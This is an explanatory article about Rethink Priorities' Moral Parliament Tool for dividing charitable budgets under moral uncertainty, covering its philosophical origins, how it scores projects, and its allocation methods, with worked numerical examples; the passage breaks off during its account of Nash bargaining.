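# Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

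## The parliament idea and the tool built on it

The Moral Parliament Tool is a web application for dividing money among charitable projects when donors are unsure, or disagree, about what matters morally. The user picks some moral views, gives each a number of seats in an imaginary parliament, and selects the projects to consider and a rule for settling disagreements. The tool then computes how to divide the budget. Rethink Priorities released it in July 2024. This research organisation does much of its work for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good.

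A donor with $10,000 might be choosing between research to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, a campaign for better conditions on chicken farms, and tuberculosis treatment in poor countries. She does not know how likely the research is to succeed or how many hens the campaign would reach, and more evidence would help with both. But even with all the evidence she could want, she might still be unable to decide, because she is not sure how much each group of beneficiaries should count. Most of the people who would benefit from averting a catastrophe are not yet born, the campaign benefits chickens, and the treatment benefits people alive today.

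That second kind of hesitation is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is right rather than about the facts. Philosophers describe it with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. The donor might have a credence of 0.5 in a view on which future people count as much as present ones, 0.3 in a view that gives great weight to animal suffering, and 0.2 in a view on which only people alive now matter. What should she do with the money, given these credences?

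The philosopher Nick Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009) sets out two obstacles to treating the three views like the possible outcomes of a bet and maximising expected value. First, many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected value, so the method already favours some theories over others. Second, even theories that do require maximising something may lack a common unit. His example is an action that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, as might happen when someone creates a new person who is happy, but less happy than everybody else. Someone who gives some credence to the view that the total matters and the rest to the view that the average matters has no clear way to weigh the 5 against the 2.

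### Bostrom and Ord's parliament

Bostrom was working on the problem with Toby Ord, a fellow philosopher at Oxford, and the post describes their best answer so far. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the uncertain person does what the parliament decides. *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. The egoists get their way on most things. The utilitarians trade their influence on the many issues they care little about for a concession on one they care about a great deal. The person ends up donating part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise living selfishly. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that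 was not literally correct and was "a bit under-determined".

A fuller statement came twelve years later from Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They test the parliament against its rivals on a small case. Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters too but that of clams does not, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% that eating pork is simply forbidden. Each view permits different dishes:

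| Dish | Views that permit it | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Human welfare | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Vertebrate welfare; no pork | 50% |
| Lentil curry | All-animal welfare; no pork | 30% |

If Kira follows the single theory she finds most likely, a rule called My Favourite Theory, she eats the pie. But the result depends on how one counts theories. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, but splits that credence evenly over ten versions of it, has only 9% in each, and would have to follow a rival theory they give 10%. If Kira instead picks the dish most likely to be permissible (My Favourite Option), she eats the linguine. That rule avoids the counting problem but ignores stakes, so it gives a slightly less enjoyable dinner as much weight as the slaughter of an animal.

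Maximising expected choiceworthiness does take stakes into account. Each theory assigns a number to how good or bad each option is, Kira weights the numbers by her credences, and she takes the option with the highest total, which is probably the curry. This approach has the most support among philosophers, and Newberry and Ord treat it as the main competitor to the parliament. They raise two objections. First, there is no widely accepted way to compare the numbers across theories, which is again Bostrom's problem of the missing unit. Second, a theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine the decision even if one hardly believes it, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For example, a view on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person could govern most of the life of someone who gives it very little credence.

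A theory's power in the parliament depends only on its credence, so a theory that implies higher stakes gets no extra seats. But a bloc with more than half the seats could still win every vote, leaving minorities unprotected. Newberry and Ord address this with a voting rule that Bostrom's post had already sketched. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes, propose new options and make deals. They believe that a lottery will decide the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

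A made-up example shows why the false belief matters. Suppose 60 delegates favour option A and 40 favour option B. Each side values its own option at 1 and the other's at 0, and a compromise C is worth 0.8 to both. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 have no reason to negotiate, because they can vote for A and get 1. If they expect a lottery, voting for A is worth only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 to them, which is less than the 0.8 they would get from C. Voting for B is worth 0.4 to the minority, so both sides vote for C, and it wins the actual majority count. A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. The false belief doesn't protect the minority when no acceptable compromise exists. The 60 then vote for A, and A wins because the minority's 40% chance was never real.

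Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding middle options. For example, theory 1 might score option A at 10 and option B at 0, theory 2 might do the reverse, and both might score a third option at 4. If theory 1 has weight *w*, A's expected score is 10*w* and B's is 10(1 − *w*). One of these is always at least 5, so maximising expected choiceworthiness never selects the third option. If the third option scored 6 on both theories, it would win, but only when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Delegates who bargain could settle on the third option in either case. It is less clear that they should when it scores 4, since a coin toss between A and B would give each theory an expected score of 5.

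The proposal shares a serious defect with other voting systems. If three theories each hold a third of the seats and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bringing these choices to the parliament one pair at a time therefore produces circular verdicts. More generally, a person who decides each question separately can make a series of decisions that every one of their theories ranks below some other series they could have chosen. Putting all of life's choices into a single motion would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord regard the circularity as close to unavoidable for any method that escapes fanaticism, and they advise convening the parliament wherever common sense suggests it.

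For Kira's dinner, they think the parliament would most plausibly choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They reach this conclusion by guessing how the delegates would bargain. The guess is good with four theories and three dishes, but it would be much less reliable with a dozen theories and a long list of charities.

### From thought experiment to web application

The tool keeps the proportional seats, so someone who is 50% confident in Kantian ethics and 50% in common-sense morality could give each of them ten delegates. It replaces the open-ended negotiation with eight fixed formulas for calculating a result from the delegates' scores, and the user chooses which to apply. Some formulas are modelled on voting, some on bargaining, and some on older proposals for handling moral uncertainty.

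A program that runs several procedures side by side is a natural extension of the parliament idea, because Newberry and Ord had already pointed out that the rival approaches are themselves parliaments with unusual rules. My Favourite Theory gives absolute power to the largest party. My Favourite Option is a vote in which delegates approve every option they find permissible and may not make deals. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is a vote in which delegates score each option and the highest total wins.

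The tool leaves out the imagined lottery, which Newberry and Ord thought the strongest candidate for a voting rule, from its eight options. Its delegates also decide only how to split one budget, so they can't give way on one subject to win on another, as Bostrom's utilitarians did. Any trade has to take place within the budget. In exchange, users get an answer they can reproduce, and they can change one assumption at a time to see how the result changes.

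Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller developed the tool, and Hayley Clatterbuck and Bob Fischer wrote the post introducing it. All four belong to Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, which David Moss oversees. In a public Q&A in August 2024, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues said the team turns philosophical and strategic problems that affect decisions into problems it can model. Its earlier projects include the Moral Weight Project, which compares the welfare of different species, and the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which estimates how much good various interventions do per dollar.

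That earlier model can rank interventions, but its makers did not design it to show how a donor should split a sum of money. *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* (Charitable Resource Allocation Frameworks and Tools), from Rethink Priorities, presents two tools for that purpose. In the Portfolio Builder, donors enter how much they want to give, their attitude to risk, and how quickly the returns to each intervention diminish as it receives more money. The Moral Parliament Tool adds uncertainty about morality and about how to act on that uncertainty. The team released both tools in beta. Advisers who might have used the parliament with their donors found it too complicated, and Rethink Priorities later sought funding for up to a month of staff time to add a short quiz, a simpler interface and better documentation.

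Each of the tool's three parts matches a question a donor would have to answer anyway: which moral views to take seriously, what each view favours, and how to turn those views into one decision.

The first part of the tool is a set of worldviews. Each worldview is a set of numerical weights that represent a view about who matters, what matters and how to treat risk. On the tool's website, Rethink Priorities presents the worldviews as parties, and each parliamentarian belongs to one. The second part is a list of projects, each described by its scale, its risks and where its benefits go. The tool uses the weights and these descriptions to compute a score for every project under every worldview. The third part is a menu of allocation methods.

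The original version offers 19 hypothetical projects, which the team designed to bring out differences among worldviews. Some resemble familiar kinds of charity, such as the Tuberculosis Initiative, Lawyers for Chickens and the Cassandra Fund, which would raise public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Others, such as Artists without Borders, are included because some worldviews value things that health and safety work leaves out. The team warns against treating the projects as accurate descriptions of real organisations. The donor with $10,000 can therefore learn how her moral views bear on broad kinds of work, but she cannot tell which existing charity to support unless she replaces the default descriptions with her own estimates.

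### One mind or many

A parliament in the tool can represent either one uncertain person or a group, such as the staff of a foundation. A worldview gets more seats if the person has more credence in it or if more members of the group hold it, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

The two readings can also be combined. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues consider a participant who is evenly split between utilitarianism and the capabilities approach, which aims to give everyone the freedoms and resources they need to flourish. She gets one delegate for each view, so every other participant must also get two delegates. Otherwise, she would have twice as many votes as anyone else.

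The choice of reading affects what counts as a good allocation method. A single person wants a method that makes sense of her own divided opinions. Members of a group will also ask whether the method is fair and whether the losers have reason to accept the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose surveying participants about which methods they consider fairest and most legitimate. They intend the tool to support human deliberation, not replace it.

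Even when the parliament represents one person, it need not assume that a correct moral view exists. One reader of the announcement objected that describing the parliament as a response to moral uncertainty undersells it. He argued that if there are no objective moral truths, a person could think through every consideration under ideal conditions and never find the answer obvious. A parliament would then be a way to act while permanently undecided. The team agreed, and explained that it had taken its vocabulary from the philosophical literature, where the parliament began as a way to handle moral uncertainty. The tool can therefore also serve people who don't think there is a correct moral view, but for them the seats represent how strongly they are drawn to each set of values, not how likely it is to be true.

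Another reader had no use for the tool in his own giving because he firmly endorsed one form of utilitarianism and one method for acting on it. The team agreed that someone completely certain of both would learn nothing from it about where to give. But it questioned whether such certainty is warranted, and added that even he might need the tool when coordinating with people who disagree with him.

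The original tool divides money, not working time. A donor can carry out a 50-30-20 split with three transfers, but someone choosing a career usually has to pick one job, and the tool doesn't cover the skills and opportunities that choice depends on. The tool still divides budgets, but in *Navigating donation dilemmas*, Clatterbuck (2025) announced an update that lets users build new parliaments, with their own worldviews and projects, by editing a spreadsheet.

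## How a worldview scores a project

The allocation methods all use the projects' scores, which depend first on each worldview's weights. In the 2024 version, Rethink Priorities sorted these weights into five groups. The beneficiary group covers how much humans, mammals and birds, fish, and invertebrates each matter. The population group covers whether an individual is alive now, will exist soon, or might exist later. Effect type distinguishes creating good things from preventing bad ones, and value type distinguishes between pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice and equity. The risk group covers how much risk one should take for a good outcome. A weight of 1 means full importance and 0 means none. The weights in a group need not add up to 1, so a worldview can give full weight to every kind of creature.

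Three of the default worldviews show how this works. The hedonistic consequentialist cares only about pleasure and pain, so she weights each kind of animal by its capacity to feel them and gives flourishing a weight of 0. The welfarist consequentialist gives flourishing the same weight as pleasure and pain. She also gives animals much lower weights, because the team presumes that animals can't flourish in the relevant sense, which involves sophisticated experiences and desires or goods such as achievement. The Kantian believes in universal rules that protect the rights of rational creatures. She gives humans a weight of 1 and all other animals 0, and cares only about justice and equity. She also puts far more weight on averting harm than on doing good, and is highly averse to risk.

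### From weights to a score

A project's description has the same structure. In each group, or dimension, the user enters the share of the project's benefits that falls in each category, such as 90% to humans and 10% to mammals and birds. Unlike the weights, these shares should add up to 1. The user also enters the project's scale, which is how much good it would do as judged by someone who gave everything a weight of 1. By default, the Cassandra Fund's scale is more than 1,000 times that of the Tuberculosis Initiative.

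Beliefs about facts belong to the projects, so all delegates share them. Two delegates can disagree about how much future people matter, but not about how likely a campaign is to work. (In the model behind its 2026 Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities lets a worldview include some factual beliefs as well.)

To score a project, the tool takes one dimension at a time, multiplies each weight by the matching share, and adds up the results. It then multiplies these sums together, and multiplies the product by the scale:

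score = scale × (sum for dimension 1) × (sum for dimension 2) × …

Risk needs separate treatment because it concerns the spread of possible outcomes, not a particular kind of benefit. In the 2024 version, scale meant the value of a project if it succeeded, and users entered the chances of success, failure and backfiring separately. Later versions define scale as expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A risk profile gives the chances that the project will achieve various multiples of that average.

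Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its scale is 1,000 under the old definition and 100 under the new one. In the new version, its risk profile is a 10% chance of ten times the scale and a 90% chance of zero. Using the old scale in the new version would overstate the project's value tenfold.

A project might have an 80% chance of doing nothing, a 15% chance of doing ten times its scale in good, and a 5% chance of doing ten times its scale in harm. The average is 0.15 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 1, so a delegate who is neutral about risk credits the project with its full scale. A delegate who counted harms double would credit it with only half. The tool's risk-averse worldviews make similar adjustments, putting extra weight on avoiding bad or unlikely outcomes. In *AMA*, their August 2024 question session, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues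 recount that one team member was struck by how much even modest risk aversion changed the recommended portfolios.

### Four scores worked through

The healthcare version of the tool is easier to follow because Clatterbuck and colleagues leave out risk and publish all their weights and shares. In one case, a local government is dividing a grant to fight COVID-19 among options that include antivirals for hospital patients with severe disease and research on a better vaccine. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* presents the exercise as a proof of concept with hypothetical projects. The team gives every project the same scale, which can be set to 1 here, so that only the moral disagreement affects the scores. They admit that equal scale is unrealistic.

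The Rule of Rescue worldview puts people in immediate danger first. It gives a weight of 1 to the worst-off 1% of people, 0.4 to the next 9%, and 0.1 to everyone else. Half of the antivirals' benefits go to the worst-off 1%, 30% to the next group, and 10% to the group after that. The sum for this dimension is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.63. The same steps give the other sums:

| Dimension | Rule of Rescue, antivirals | Rule of Rescue, vaccine research | Utilitarian, antivirals | Utilitarian, vaccine research |
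|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse-off or better-off people | 0.63 | 0.136 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Present or future people | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incremental or systemic change | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Age of beneficiaries | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.739 |
| Saving or improving lives | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy or well-being | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | **0.310** | **0.002** | **0.300** | **0.665** |

The product for the first column is 0.63 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.91 × 1 = 0.310. Under Rule of Rescue, vaccine research would score higher than the antivirals only if its scale were more than 150 times theirs. Under the Utilitarian worldview, the antivirals would overtake the research if their scale were a little over twice that of the research.

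The published data contain a small error, since the antivirals' shares for worse-off and better-off people add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Adding the missing 0.1 would raise the Utilitarian's score for antivirals to 0.333 and Rule of Rescue's to between 0.314 and 0.359, depending on which group received it, but it would not change either worldview's preferred project.

The Utilitarian prefers vaccine research because of its age weights. It gives adults a weight of 1, children 0.42 and the elderly 0.13, and 70% of the antivirals' benefits go to the elderly. These weights are surprising, since one might expect a utilitarian to count a given gain in well-being equally at any age. With equal age weights, both projects would score exactly 0.9, and correcting the slip as well would put antivirals ahead. The ranking therefore depends on a single debatable choice about how to represent utilitarianism.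 The Rethink Priorities team spent many hours on the original tool's numbers, found it hard to agree, and concluded that many worldviews and projects could plausibly be represented in several ways.

The shares also require judgement. The team wants experts to supply them, so that participants need only state their values. But Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that "worse off" could mean poorest, sickest or historically marginalised. In their global health case, malaria treatment gives 60% of its benefits to the worst-off 1%, while cash payments to families give that group only 1%. Those figures make more sense if "worse off" means sickest. Under the worldview that aims to redress past inequalities, this choice makes the sum for malaria treatment in this dimension more than three times the sum for cash payments. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest surveying bioethicists to see how far their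 judgements agree.

### What multiplication does

Because the sums for each dimension are multiplied together, a zero in any dimension makes the whole score zero. A project that only relieves the suffering of 100 million shrimp scores zero under a worldview that gives shrimp a weight of 0, and would still score zero if it were a thousand times larger. Rule of Rescue comes close to giving vaccine research a zero because it gives future people no weight. The score stays above zero only because 10% of the benefits go to people alive now.

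Increasing a project's scale can raise a tiny score, but not a score of zero. Rethink Priorities lists a score of 0.00 for Artists without Borders under Total Welfarist Consequentialism. This is probably a small number rounded down, because the team found that a large enough scale puts the project first under almost every worldview. The exception was negative utilitarianism, which values only the relief of suffering and could give the project a true zero.

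Under person-affecting consequentialism, as the tool defines it, only people alive now count. Rethink Priorities suggests that a project against existential risk might give "most" of its benefits to future people. Suppose a project to prevent an AI catastrophe has a scale of 1,000, and 95% of its benefits go to future people. If the other weights are all 1 and risk plays no part, the person-affecting score is 50, which is the value of protecting people alive today. If all the benefits went to future people, the score would be zero, however terrible the catastrophe.

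The team notes that making the future more valuable should not change the project's score under this worldview. The formula gives that result only if the user changes the shares along with the scale. If the future benefits grow tenfold, from 950 to 9,500, the scale becomes 9,550 and the present share falls from 5% to about 0.5%, so the score is still 50. A user who multiplies the scale by ten and leaves the shares alone will get 500.

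Multiplication also assumes that the benefits in one dimension are spread evenly over the categories of the others. If a project gives half its benefits to people alive now and half to future chickens, someone who cares only about future humans should see no value in it. But the formula gives 0.5 for humans times 0.5 for the future, or a quarter of the scale. Users can avoid this by entering the two halves as separate effects, each of which then scores zero.

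Clatterbuck and colleagues confusingly call the dimensions "additive contributors" to a project's overall value, but their reported results fit multiplication better. They write that the Libertarian worldview, which puts autonomy first, strongly disfavours enforcing mask mandates. Multiplying the Libertarian's sums ranks mask mandates last of the five COVID-19 projects, with a score of 0.016, while adding them ranks mask mandates second.

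### Prohibitions and missing values

The mask mandate also shows why a worldview with absolute prohibitions fits badly into the tool. The team gives the mandate a share of −0.2 for autonomy, because it restricts choice, and 1.2 for well-being, so that the two still add up to 1. The Libertarian worldview gives autonomy a weight of 1 and well-being a weight of 0.2, so its sum is −0.2 + 0.24 = 0.04, which is very low but above zero. If the mandate's scale were about 13 times that of voluntary vaccine outreach, the mandate would score higher than the outreach under this worldview. Someone who thinks the state must never override people's choices would reject the mandate at any scale, just as the view that forbids pork in Kira's dinner would forbid the pie however good it was. The Utilitarian worldview gives autonomy no weight, so its sum is 1.2, and restricting choice raises the score.

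Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that a ban should not be modelled as a simple subtraction. They cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's work on expressing duty-based theories in terms of utility, and say that the tool's dimensions could take other forms. For example, one could add a dimension for permissible and forbidden means and give forbidden means a weight of 0. A project that relied wholly on forbidden means would then score zero, whatever its scale. But a harmless project that achieves nothing would also score zero, and someone who believes in the ban would see a difference between the two. Rethink Priorities adds that delegates who think in terms of duties might care more about what is permissible than what is valuable, and might behave differently in a parliament.

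Other values don't appear in the original dimensions. During the August 2024 question session, an environmentalist objected to an example in which a village must choose between feeding its people and preserving the forest home of an endangered monkey. None of the moral views in the example valued the forest itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues replied that the example wasn't meant to cover every reasonable view. They conceded that the tool didn't really account for the intrinsic value of nature, and that other people might find respect for God, the veneration of ancestors or beauty missing. They had designed the tool around the main values of the effective altruism community, which is mostly consequentialist, and thought people with other values could still learn from it.

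That defence is fair for a tool meant for effective altruists, but weaker for one that other groups are supposed to use. The later spreadsheet editor helps because users can add their own dimensions, though they then have to supply the new weights and shares for every worldview and project.

### Where the default numbers come from

The default animal weights come from the Moral Weight Project, in which Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can experience, here measured relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might indicate a greater capacity for welfare, combined the results in several models, and adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient. The median estimate is 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. The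 intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile are wide, at 0.002 to 0.869 for chickens and 0 to 1.149 for shrimp. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders, but considers them the best available.

Turning a welfare range into a moral weight also requires assuming that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter who has them. These assumptions suit the tool's hedonist delegate better than its other delegates. Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting the first assumption might lower the animal estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more.

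In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, Laing (2024) argued that four choices behind the estimates had favoured animals: recruiting researchers sympathetic to them, assuming hedonism, giving little weight to neuron counts, and treating a trait such as anxiety-like behaviour as equally strong evidence in a pig and a human. He estimated that different choices could have made the medians 5 to 500 times lower. Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, did not claim that any of the choices was wrong. Bob Fischer of the Moral Weight Project replied that the important question was whether they were wrong. He also listed choices that had gone against animals, such as lowering an estimate when evidence about a trait was missing. In *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* (2025), Laing called for a new project without the original researchers.

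In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objected that the main model records traits as present or absent when many come in degrees, and that poorly studied species may score low only because nobody has looked for the traits in them. Fischer agreed with these and Brobin's other criticisms. He called the models "toy models" that no one should trust on their own, and said the alternatives deserve low confidence too. Correcting the two flaws would move the estimates in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

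An error in an animal's moral weight directly affects the scores. Under Total Welfarist Consequentialism, Rethink Priorities lists Lawyers for Chickens first of nine projects, with a score of 137.42, ahead of Pandemics No More with 113.46. If all the benefits of Lawyers for Chickens go to chickens, lowering their weight by a fifth would put the project below Pandemics No More. Dividing the weight by five, the low end of Laing's estimate, would lower the score to about 27, well below the Tuberculosis Initiative's 53.81.

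Rethink Priorities chose the default scales to give intuitive rankings of the projects under each worldview. If the team adjusts a scale until the Kantian ranks projects as one would expect a Kantian to, that ranking isn't evidence that the tool represents Kantians well. This circularity is limited because each project has one scale for all worldviews, so raising it to correct one delegate's ranking also raises the project's score with every other delegate who sees any value in it. Users can still see from the defaults how changing a weight changes a ranking, which suits the team's mainly educational purpose.

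Users can replace the scales with their own, but the numbers are hard to estimate. To set a scale for the Cassandra Fund, a donor would have to estimate how long and how happy the future would be if humanity survived. She would also have to decide whether a fund that helped avert a catastrophe should get credit for all of that future or only part of it.

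## How the parliament turns scores into a budget

In the COVID-19 case, vaccine research scores 0.665 and antivirals 0.300 under the Utilitarian worldview, while under Rule of Rescue they score 0.002 and 0.310. Suppose each worldview has ten seats and the parliament must divide a grant between the two projects. A delegate values an allocation by multiplying each project's score by its share of the money and adding the results. An even split is worth about 0.48 to a Utilitarian delegate and 0.16 to a Rule of Rescue delegate. This calculation assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first.

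The eight methods lead to very different results:

| Method | Rule | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The worldview with the most seats gets its favourite allocation | None, as the seats are equal |
| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness | The allocation with the highest average value, weighted by seats, wins | 100% to vaccine research |
| Maximin | The allocation that gives the least satisfied worldview the most value wins | 98.5% to antivirals |
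| Approval voting | Delegates approve every allocation they value above a threshold, and the one with most approvals wins | Depends on the threshold |
| Borda voting | Projects earn points for their place in each delegate's ranking, and the highest total wins | Tie |
| Ranked-choice voting | The weakest project drops out and its votes pass to the voters' next choices, until one project has a majority | Tie |
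| Moral Marketplace | Each worldview spends a share of the budget equal to its share of the seats | 50% to each |
| Nash bargaining | As in Moral Marketplace, but worldviews can agree on an allocation they all prefer | 50% to each |

Borda and ranked-choice voting always give all the money to one project, because the delegates vote on projects. The other six methods choose among allocations, though the winning allocation may still put everything into one project.

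### Largest party, highest average, best minimum

Under My Favourite Theory, one extra Utilitarian delegate would break the deadlock and send the whole grant to vaccine research, while one extra Rule of Rescue delegate would send it all to antivirals. The method is simple and never compares one worldview's scores with another's, but it ignores how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone with 51% credence in a theory on which option A is slightly better than option B, and 49% in a theory on which A is enormously worse, and My Favourite Theory picks A in this case.

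Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects vaccine research because its average score is 0.334, against 0.305 for antivirals. Moving the whole grant from antivirals to vaccine research raises the Utilitarian's score by 0.365 and lowers Rule of Rescue's by 0.308. Splitting the grant can't beat funding vaccine research alone, since each dollar moved to antivirals lowers the average score by the same amount.

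Supporters of this method argue that because expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, it should be the standard for uncertainty about morality too. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while moral theories may have no shared unit. They also think a morally uncertain person should look for a good compromise between her theories rather than a good bet on them.

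Maximin gives nearly the opposite result. Vaccine research has almost no value under Rule of Rescue, so that worldview's score for the allocation stays below the Utilitarian's until antivirals have 98.5% of the money. At that point both scores are about 0.305, and moving more money to antivirals would make the Utilitarian's score the lower one. Maximin, as Clatterbuck and colleagues define it, doesn't depend on seat numbers, so the result would be the same if the Utilitarian held 19 of the 20 seats. This strongly protects a minority in a group, but for a single person it protects a view she barely believes as much as one she is nearly sure of.

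### Comparing values between worldviews

If each worldview's scores are rescaled so that its favourite project gets 1, the Utilitarian gives vaccine research 1 and antivirals 0.451, while Rule of Rescue gives them 0.007 and 1. The averages become 0.503 for research and 0.725 for antivirals, so expected choiceworthiness now allocates the whole grant to antivirals. Maximin still favours antivirals, but their share falls from 98.5% to about 64%. Also setting each worldview's least favourite project to 0 makes the two averages equal.

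These changes only alter how many of the Utilitarian's points equal one of Rule of Rescue's, an exchange rate that neither worldview determines. What each worldview values stays the same, and so does how strongly it prefers one project to the other, relative to its other preferences.

Multiplication gives selective worldviews small scores. Under the worldview that aims to redress past inequalities, the highest-scoring COVID-19 project gets only 0.097, while the lowest-scoring one gets 0.246 under the Utilitarian worldview. The first worldview therefore has much less influence when the tool averages raw scores, even with the same number of seats. One could still defend the raw scores on the ground that every weight uses the same scale.

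It is unclear whether the tool rescales each worldview's scores. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that with six equally represented worldviews and five projects, expected choiceworthiness gives the whole budget to vaccine research. Adding up the raw scores from their weights produces the same result, with 1.34 for research and 1.21 for vaccine outreach. If each worldview's top score were set to 1, outreach would win by 3.79 to 3.37. This suggests that the healthcare version uses raw scores, but its maximin result fits them less well. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a very even allocation under maximin, while raw scores without diminishing returns would put about 64% of the money into outreach.

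An example in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, by Rethink Priorities' chief executive (Davis 2025), makes a good case for rescaling. In the example, a person has 10% credence in contractualism, roughly the view that our actions must be justifiable to each person they affect, and 0.1% credence in a version that recommends the same actions but multiplies all the stakes by 100,000. The second version carries a thousand times as much weight in the average as the first, though the person hardly believes it. Rescaling prevents this by removing the multiplier.

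Rescaling has its own cost, however, because it can make the result depend on options nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is torn between two kinds of utilitarianism and has four applications to consider:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
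| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives the theories equal credence and rescales them so that each has the same distance between its best and worst option. Without the rat experiments, that distance is already 10 for both, and eradication wins. Adding the rat experiments increases the first theory's distance to 70, so each of its points counts for a seventh as much and cash transfers narrowly beat eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by leaving out options that are worse than some alternative on every theory when measuring the distance.

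### Voting

Borda and ranked-choice voting don't need an exchange rate, because they use only each delegate's ranking of the projects. Under Borda, with five projects, a first place can earn four points, a second place three, and so on down to zero. On the published weights for the six healthcare worldviews, vaccine outreach wins with 17 points, followed by air filtration in schools with 12 and vaccine research with 11. Two worldviews rank research first, but two others rank it last. No worldview ranks outreach below third.

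Ranked-choice voting produces the same winner by elimination. Research and outreach start with two first-choice votes each, antivirals and air filtration have one each, and mask mandates have none. After the last three projects are eliminated, the votes for antivirals and air filtration pass to outreach, which beats research by four to two.

Borda voting uses only each worldview's ranking of the projects, so it discards the strength of preferences. Under the capabilities worldview, outreach scores 0.240 and research 0.239, and this gap counts as much as any other difference of one place. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider voting inappropriate for theories that also measure how much better one option is than another. Adding or removing one project can also change which of the others wins, because a project's Borda points depend on how many listed projects it beats.

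Approval voting keeps some information about how strongly each worldview prefers one allocation to another. Davis says the tool's version finds the best allocation for each worldview and checks how close other allocations come to it. In the two-worldview case, if delegates approve any allocation worth at least 60% of their best, both sides approve every split that gives antivirals between about 60% and 73% of the grant. If the threshold is 80%, no split satisfies both sides, and the outcome depends on a tie-breaking rule that the user can also change. Davis sees no natural place to set the threshold.

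An allocation can also win an approval vote without broad support. In Clatterbuck and colleagues' six-worldview parliament, the winning allocation divides the money between vaccine research and outreach, and only half the voters approve of it.

### Separate spending and bargaining

Under Moral Marketplace, each worldview controls its own share of the budget. In the two-worldview case, the Utilitarian half of the grant goes to research and the Rule of Rescue half to antivirals.

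The best argument for splitting money this way is that many people already find it reasonable. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory, which values a dollar for deworming five times as highly as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in the second, which reverses the ratio. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would send her whole fortune to deworming, but Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split it 60-40. A split also limits fanaticism, because a theory with 1% credence determines how only 1% of the money is spent.

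Separate spending can be wasteful, though. In another of their cases, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If half her money pays for fertility treatment and the other half for contraception, the effects cancel out. On both theories, it would be better for her to give everything to a charity that supplies malaria nets.

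Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the theories trade before they spend. They call their proposal Moral Marketplace Theory, but it is closer to the tool's Nash bargaining than to the tool's Moral Marketplace, which has no trading.

Two worldviews can both gain by trading. In an invented example, one worldview scores three projects at 10, 0 and 8, and another scores them at 0, 10 and 8. If each spends half the budget on its favourite, each gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree to spend the whole budget on the third project, each gets 8. No such deal exists when the only options are vaccine research and antivirals, because moving any money from one to the other makes one worldview worse off.

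When several deals are possible, the rule of the mathematician John Nash selects the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(first side's value − its fallback) × (second side's value − its fallback)

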